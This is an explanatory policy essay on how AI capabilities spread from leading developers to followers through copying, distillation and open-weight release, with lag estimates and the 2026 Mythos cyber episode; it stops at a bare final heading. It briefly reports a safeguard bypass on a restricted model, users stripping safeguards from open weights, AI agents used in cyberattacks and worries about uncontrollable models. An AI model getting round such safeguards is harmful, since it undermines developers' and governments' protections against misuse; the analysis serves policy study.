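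Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worthless until their performance passes a threshold. When an efficiency gain lifts only the largest developers above that threshold, it can concentrate the market, at least until further gains lift their competitors too.

### Secret methods and uneven gains

The formula treats everyone as having the same chips and methods. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this about GPT-4. Some leading companies also design their own chips and can use them earlier or more cheaply than outsiders.

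A secret method that makes training 10 times as efficient would add about 1.5 years to the delay in the example, because the others would need that long to make up the difference through shared progress. The delay would keep growing only if the leader's private methods improved faster than everyone else's.

The evidence does not show that the largest spenders have the best secret methods. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same MMLU-Pro score. Microsoft, one of the most efficient developers in their data, was about 60 times as efficient as small developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were so imprecise that they were consistent with no advantage. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency more than 40-fold.

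These figures come mostly from one test and exclude reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues also count distillation as part of a developer's efficiency, so some of the apparent savings may depend on compute from another training run.

Published methods can also favour large developers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so g may be smaller for small budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would stop improving, and the access effect would end before it reached the research group.

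But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They might find different methods if that growth stopped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the possibility that compute requirements fall faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21 FLOP, but has too little data to test this.

### Access without training

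The example so far assumes that each developer has only the models it can train itself. But the research group could pay to use the leader's model as soon as it went on sale. It could also download an open-weight model of similar quality. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by only about four months on average since January 2026. Spies or criminals could steal a closed model's weights even sooner.

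Many users can avoid the six-year wait through these routes, but only if a developer sells access, publishes its model's weights or fails to protect them. The formula is therefore most useful for estimating when a capability will spread even if every developer that has it tries to keep it private.

A group that downloads a model also needs chips to run it. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A small group with the same weights as a leading developer can run far fewer copies, which limits it in any use that depends on volume.

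### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

Pilz and colleagues concluded that most dangerous capabilities will first appear in models trained by the largest investors, which is also the assumption behind compute thresholds.

Recent gains in cyber capabilities fit this prediction. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and recorded some of the largest jumps since its testing began. Both companies are among the largest buyers of AI compute. This supports the claim about large investors as a group, but it is not evidence that the largest training run always produces the most dangerous model.

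A developer can also be the first to have a capability without being the first to know about it. Without thorough testing, it may release a model before anyone notices what the model can do, and malicious users may be among those who find out.

Pilz and colleagues made an exception for specialised biological models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, that much compute costs about $70. The 2023 executive order's special threshold for biological models is a thousand times higher than AlphaFold's training compute. DeepMind is a wealthy laboratory, but a much poorer one could have paid for the final training run. Pilz and colleagues worried that similar tools, such as models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host,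 could help someone develop a biological weapon.

The exception shows that the formula can rank developers by budget only if they are training similar models for the same task. A general-purpose chatbot and a protein model gain very different amounts of useful biological knowledge from the same compute. For specialised models, the scarce input may be data from expensive experiments, so data efficiency, which Tucker and colleagues originally studied, becomes important again. Their example of misuse was the deepfake, a fabricated video of a real person. A system available at the time could make one from as few as 32 video frames, and they argued that deepfakes would be much less disruptive if each required thousands of hours of footage.

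The prediction is therefore reasonable for dangers that depend on broad, high performance, such as advanced hacking, but weak for dangers that a narrow model can create. Pilz and colleagues expected most dangers to be of the first kind, but that is a judgement about the technology and can't be derived from the formula.

Once a capability spreads, the leader's continued progress also protects better in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a better model may find and repair flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. In biology, a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is dangerous whether or not a better model exists. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

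## How quickly capabilities spread from the leading developers

If compute efficiency grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer whose budget stays at one-tenth of the leader's could match the leader's newest model in about a year and a half. In practice, developers have caught up faster. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of benchmark scores and found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

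One reason is that the followers' budgets also grow. Another is that followers can copy methods, train on a stronger model's answers, or download a finished model instead of doing all the work themselves.

### Training a rival model independently

A developer that trains its own model needs chips, data, researchers and a lot of compute for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using it more efficiently. To do so, they would need improvements that help them more than they help their richer rivals.

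Poorer developers may invent better methods. They have a strong incentive to, and they can take more risks because a small training run costs less if it fails. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running.

However, a developer also needs compute to test whether a new method works at large scale, and the richer companies can pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The biggest advances of recent years, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Ho concludes that the richer developers probably innovate at least as fast as the poorer ones, although some of those advances may not have needed much compute to discover.

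### Copying methods

Copying a method is cheaper than inventing it, but the copier still needs skilled researchers to fill in whatever the inventor left out, and compute to test the result.

An academic team built a model similar to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, within seven months. Before DeepMind published the details, the team knew only the broad outline of the design. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train.

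Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its very speculative figure for o1. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Even a developer that could copy a leading model perfectly would need time to train it. If the training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do their own research despite copying. Richer companies copy too, and they can read DeepSeek's papers and hire its staff.

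### Distillation

Distillation gives followers an advantage that leaders mostly lack, because it requires someone else to have built a better model. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders can usually see only the teacher's written answers, so they train the student on those instead. The answers contain worked solutions, which the student can imitate without having to discover them by trial and error.

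In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs, and it doesn't need many of them. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or 4 billion tokens in all. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the largest Qwen2.5 model had learned from 18 trillion tokens in pre-training, about 4,500 times as many.

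The table gives the scores that Epoch AI compiled for R1 and four models distilled from it. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA tests PhD-level science. R1 uses only some of its weights for each token, and the table counts only those.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
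| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The compute saved by distillation therefore depends heavily on the test. The students needed several times less compute than ordinary pre-training to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.

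Ho looked for evidence on broader ability and found little. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it explains at most that sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

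Ho guesses from this that distillation lets a developer nearly match the frontier's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If the saving were threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would compete as though it had almost a third.

The follower still needs a decent model to start from. For reasoning across many kinds of task, it also needs to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Finally, it needs continued access to the teacher model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission, and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A leading developer could cut off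 this access by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers.

### Downloading a finished model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only the hardware to run it, but the best models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even with each weight rounded to four bits, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of eighteen H100s.

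Most users can rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running one long simulated cyberattack with different models, based on 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

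A developer can't recall an open-weight model. Users can strip out its safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. But developers choose whether to release the weights, and some have changed their policies. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, yet in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model only through its own service. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

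Smaller open-weight models can run on a personal computer. At four bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI inferred that any frontier capability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year.

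That conclusion may be too broad. The finding dates from August 2025, and these measures mostly score short answers, so they reveal little about whether a small model can complete a task that takes many hours, such as attacking a company's network.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the lag take the best open-weight model on a given day and measure how long before then the leaders were at the same level. The four-month average for 2026 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

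This test is lenient because the open-weight model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that the frontier has risen since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

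Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest gap was the first, as no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this estimate follows many of the same models as the other estimate. It is longer partly because it covers that early period and treats two models as equal only when they are within one point of each other.

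Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, came out in January 2026, a little under six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, though its estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a large difference of this kind when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind.

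CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. It then combined the results in the way examiners compare students who have answered different questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap may be smaller on the mathematics test because DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained for public tests, or because both models scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference.

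Leading companies also have models that outsiders can't test. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. A lag measured between release dates leaves out that period. The release date is still the right starting point for a company that wants to repair its software before attackers get a comparable model, because the company can't use the closed model before then.

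Evaluations can also underestimate open-weight models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated these models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

Kimi K3 revived the argument about how far behind Chinese models were. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, disputed estimate of six to nine. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

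Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the strongest models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

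Although Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, it broke into a small, poorly defended network on its own, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders.

AISI's own tests, published shortly before the weights came out, put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The two studies used different tests, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the lag has grown.

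| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Models on a consumer card and the frontier | August 2025 | A year or less |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, with private tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
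| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, many benchmarks | December 2026 | 3 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag behind the leading developers come from broad indexes of benchmark scores. A lag of six to eight months is a safer assumption for cyber capabilities and for tests that developers can't prepare for.

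Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models' lag behind the leading models is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. They find that this time roughly halved from each era to the next, falling to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They say a closed developer pulls ahead at the start of each era, and the others then work out how it did so.

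The result rests on only three eras and depends on the choice of models and tests. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, open-weight models took six months to catch up. The figure for the reasoning era is just as sensitive. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, open-weight models did not match o1-preview until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, but on Raschka's index the original R1 matched it that January, after 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

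The lag also depends on how often followers release models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model was available by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If each new model starts two months behind and the next arrives six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight before it drops again, and averages five months. With a year between releases, it averages eight months.

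Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules and tighter blocks on distillation were already delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

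### A steady lag and a growing gap in compute

Ho found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown somewhat, while the lag in capabilities had stayed roughly constant. Both can be true because a lag measured in months depends on how fast the leader is advancing as well as how far ahead it is.

Effective compute, which counts better software as well as more operations, makes this easier to see. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the follower, and the leader's grows b-fold a year. The follower is then where the leader was

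ln(R) ÷ ln(b) years ago.

If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, chips improve 1.49-fold and software improves 3-fold, the leader's effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. A tenfold gap in effective compute then puts the follower ten months behind. If distillation lets the follower match the leader with a third of the compute, the lag falls to about five months. That is close to the measured lags, but the inputs are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

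If both developers' budgets grow at the same rate, R and the lag stay the same while the difference in dollars keeps growing. If the leader's budget grows from $1 billion to $3.5 billion and the follower's from $100 million to $350 million, the two are still ten months apart, but the difference between their budgets has risen from $900 million to $3.15 billion. With the extra money, the leader can run more experiments and more copies of its models.

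The ratio between the leader's effective compute and a follower's can grow while the lag stays the same, if the frontier moves faster. A six-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 3-fold when the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 10-fold when it grows a hundredfold. The frontier seems to have sped up. Epoch AI finds that its index rises 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a four-month lag corresponds to almost 5 points instead of 2.

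Distillation can also hide a growing compute gap, because a student model benefits whenever its teacher model improves, even if another developer paid for the improvement. This works only while the student's developer still has access to the teacher.

In April 2026 Ho thought the compute gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and its domestic chip production lags. Ho found the outcome after that much harder to predict. Leading developers can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. If that becomes a large advantage, followers could fall further behind even if the compute gap stays tenfold.

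## Separate plans for new capabilities and for widely available ones

While only a few companies have a capability, a government can ask each of them what its models can do and who may use them. Some months later, anyone may be able to download a model with the same capability, and the government then has to prepare for users it can't identify. Researchers gradually came to treat the two situations as separate problems that need different tools.

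### How one question became two

The 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues on data efficiency covered both competition between companies and misuse. Three years later, Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to dividing up governments' work. The largest spenders probably reach most dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing them addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Because others later reach the same capabilities, Pilz and colleagues also asked how society could prepare, and advised governments to "respond early to offense-dominant capabilities", meaning those that help attackers much more than defenders.

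In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) focus on preparation. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread, from measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures, such as flood defences, limit the damage from warming and others cut emissions.

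Their nine recommendations cover both new and widely available capabilities. "Build an External Scrutiny Ecosystem" and "Employ staged release" apply to the leading developers, while "Use Defensive AI" and "Invest in Adaptation" prepare for others gaining the same capabilities. They recommend staged release mainly because it gives society more time to adapt, so it also helps prepare for diffusion.

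In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with a frontier target, such as knowing how fast the best models are improving, from those with a fixed-capability target, such as preventing a novice from hacking the power grid. A government can pursue a frontier target by continuing to watch the few largest projects, but a fixed-capability target requires it to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Export controls on chips, for example, can limit how many organisations build a world-class cluster, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

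Bernardi and colleagues reported that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. As the number of developers grows, rules tied to a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to individual citizens, which the researchers considered impractical and undesirable.

By 2026, some of the questions had become practical and concerned speed. In April, Anthropic gave selected companies a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. A month later, it wanted to know how quickly people could check and fix the flaws the model found.

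### Tools for the frontier

Evaluations test what a model can do, preferably before its release. Some give the model a task, such as a simulated cyberattack. Others, called uplift trials, measure how much the model helps people with a task, such as the steps towards making a biological weapon. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a warning that the time to prepare had already begun.

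A government can use reports of large training runs, like those the 2023 executive order required, to decide where to look before there is a model to test. Pilz and colleagues also wanted governments to require leading developers to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities. They suggested that cloud companies could develop ways to shut down models that are causing harm.

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, watches how they use it, and then widens access. The developer usually keeps the weights, so it can block some requests or cut off a customer.

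These tools depend heavily on developers' cooperation. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Britain's AI institute had reportedly not received frontier models before their release. The institute later gained such access, but in September 2026 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. A government that relies on voluntary testing can therefore be unaware of a new capability just when it needs to know about it.

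### Tools for diffusion

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI harm as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and this leads to wider damage. Frontier oversight addresses development and spread, while adaptation addresses the later steps through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

The table applies these categories to two threats. The cyberattack examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and the pathogen examples come from measures proposed by Toner and by Pilz and colleagues.

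| Type of adaptation | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the dangerous act harder or more costly | Detect intruders early, prosecute them across borders | Screen DNA orders, control laboratory equipment |
| Defence: reduce the chance that the act succeeds | Find and repair software flaws, share warnings | Monitor for disease, stockpile protective equipment |
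| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Provide backup power, rehearse restarting the grid | Scale up production of vaccines and treatments |

Some of these measures, such as screening DNA orders, keep working after a capability spreads. A person with a design for a virus still needs the physical DNA, and many laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. The seller can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and refuse a suspicious one. This check works whichever AI model the customer used, and whether or not that model had safeguards. But screening fails if some sellers don't take part or if a new sequence looks harmless.

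Hardening software means removing weaknesses before an attacker finds them and limiting what an intruder can reach. AI models can already do part of this cheaply. The UK government spent £13,000 on model usage in a month-long search for weaknesses across nine of its organisations. The models traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners can't do. The organisations repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

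Leading developers can also use their better models and larger supply of chips to defend others. Their advantage is largest against individuals and smallest against hostile states, which can train models close to the frontier. Defenders need permission to use such models. An automated defence might have to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for a human, and a system that looks for AI-driven manipulation might have to read private messages.

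### The time available to prepare

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". This period links the two plans, because oversight of the frontier largely determines how much time everyone else has to prepare.

Suppose people recognise a capability on date F, malicious users get it on date W, and the necessary preparations take time P. Society is ready in time only if

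P ≤ W − F.

If an open-weight model matches a closed model six months after its release, but nobody notices the dangerous capability until two months after release, society has four months to prepare. Preparations that take nine months would finish five months late. If testers instead find the capability three months before release, and developers delay the open-weight model by two months, society has eleven months, which is enough time to finish.

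Toner recommends both earlier warning and limited delay. Bernardi and colleagues suggest a way to shorten P as well. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt, meaning the ability to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. A country that already has an incident reporting system and people trained to respond doesn't have to set these up after the warning arrives. But they point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

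The interval can also be much shorter than the usual lag between models. For example, a new technique may suddenly make existing open-weight models much better at hacking. W and F are then almost the same date, and only preparations that began earlier can help.

### When to release a model's weights

Releasing a model's weights ends the period in which outsiders lack its new capabilities, and the developer can't reverse the release. If a model is advanced enough to be dangerous, Pilz and colleagues recommend giving its weights only to responsible researchers.

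Open release also has benefits, since it lets outsiders examine a model, encourages innovation, and spreads power among more companies. Bernardi and colleagues argue that better adaptation would let society keep more of these benefits, because restricting openness is otherwise the main way to prevent serious harm.

How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. Another open-weight model adds little if an equally good one exists, but the developer of the first model at a given level decides when everyone gets the capability. It would therefore be sensible to compare a new model with existing open-weight models, with safeguards removed, and check whether defenders have prepared for the difference.

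Lawfare describes an evaluation in which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was competitive with leading American models on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting a leading closed model does little to prevent attacks that Kimi K2.5 can already carry out, but it can still delay attacks that require more skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

Toner sees value in the usual pattern of keeping frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. But this delay ends when any capable developer publishes its weights, and governments can't rely on developers in other countries to wait.

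### Mythos Preview and the attacks of autumn 2026

Anthropic tried to use such an interval when it released Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair important software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

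Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on early results, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free and often maintained by volunteers. The results show where the work slowed down.

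| Progress by May 22, 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The number reported includes some flaws that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without further checks. From the share confirmed so far, the company estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of this severity. Maintainers had repaired about 2% of these. The repair count was early, since the industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to write fixes.

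Companies worked faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Mythos Preview greatly shortened the time needed to find flaws, but P in the formula also includes the time people need to check the findings, write repairs and install them.

Keeping the most capable models restricted also proved difficult. The US imposed export controls because someone found a way around the safeguards on a later model. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the government allowed Anthropic in June to restore access for selected organisations. In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

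By October, Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access for vetted security professionals, while the company's public models continued to block most cyber work. But when Anthropic (2026) announced a further programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, it acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

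By then the interval was probably almost over. If open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, one comparable to Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November, although the lag for any single model can differ widely from the average.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, exhaustively and cheaply.

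The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Project Glasswing looked mainly for unknown flaws in widely used software, so even complete success would have left many of these weaknesses in place for each organisation to remove itself. The attacks were also easy to detect because the agents made so many attempts, though future tools may be harder to detect.

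The report doesn't give the number of attacks or separate those that used open models from those that used resold access. It supports the claim that cheap AI makes ordinary carelessness more dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much harm the release of open weights caused. Three weeks earlier, officials had noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

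The next interval may already have begun. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI institute had built. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, they could do the same between April and July 2027. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours.

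### Whether resilience should lead

Toner argues that governments should put most of their effort into resilience. She objects to trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking up weights and building safeguards into models. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants but eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

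The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear controls required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that when a capable model runs on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

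Pilz and colleagues doubt that resilience will always be enough. In some fields, better technology may keep favouring attackers however much defenders invest, as it probably does with missiles. They think the spread of some biological capabilities might be an unacceptable risk, and want governments to prepare ways to restrict them. They also worry about models that nobody can control, which would be of little use for defence, and discuss a coordinated pause in development. Toner excludes such models from her argument because society has no comparable experience to draw on.

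Even in cybersecurity, attackers have the advantage for now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Pilz and colleagues anticipated this problem of permission, which a better model alone won't solve.

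The two positions overlap. Toner supports temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, and Pilz and colleagues accept that full control "may remain an elusive goal". Toner also admits that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years.

The remaining disagreement depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do and how long the defence takes to build. In software, a defence that stops most attacks is valuable because backups and repairs can limit the damage from the rest. With a contagious pathogen, one successful attack could be catastrophic, and a universal flu vaccine is unlikely to be ready within a lag of a few months. So delay is more valuable in biology than in software, but it can't replace preparation in either field. Measures such as DNA screening have to start before an open-weight model has the dangerous capability.

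## Why training compute is a weakening measure of risk

Governments can prepare for a dangerous capability only if someone notices it early, but nobody can test every new model closely. Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds only as a cheap first filter for choosing the few models to test closely.

A filter like this can miss a dangerous model below the threshold (a false negative) or flag a harmless one above it (a false positive). False positives waste developers' and regulators' time, but later tests can correct them. False negatives are harder to correct because nobody tests the models that the filter misses.

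### Hooker's critique

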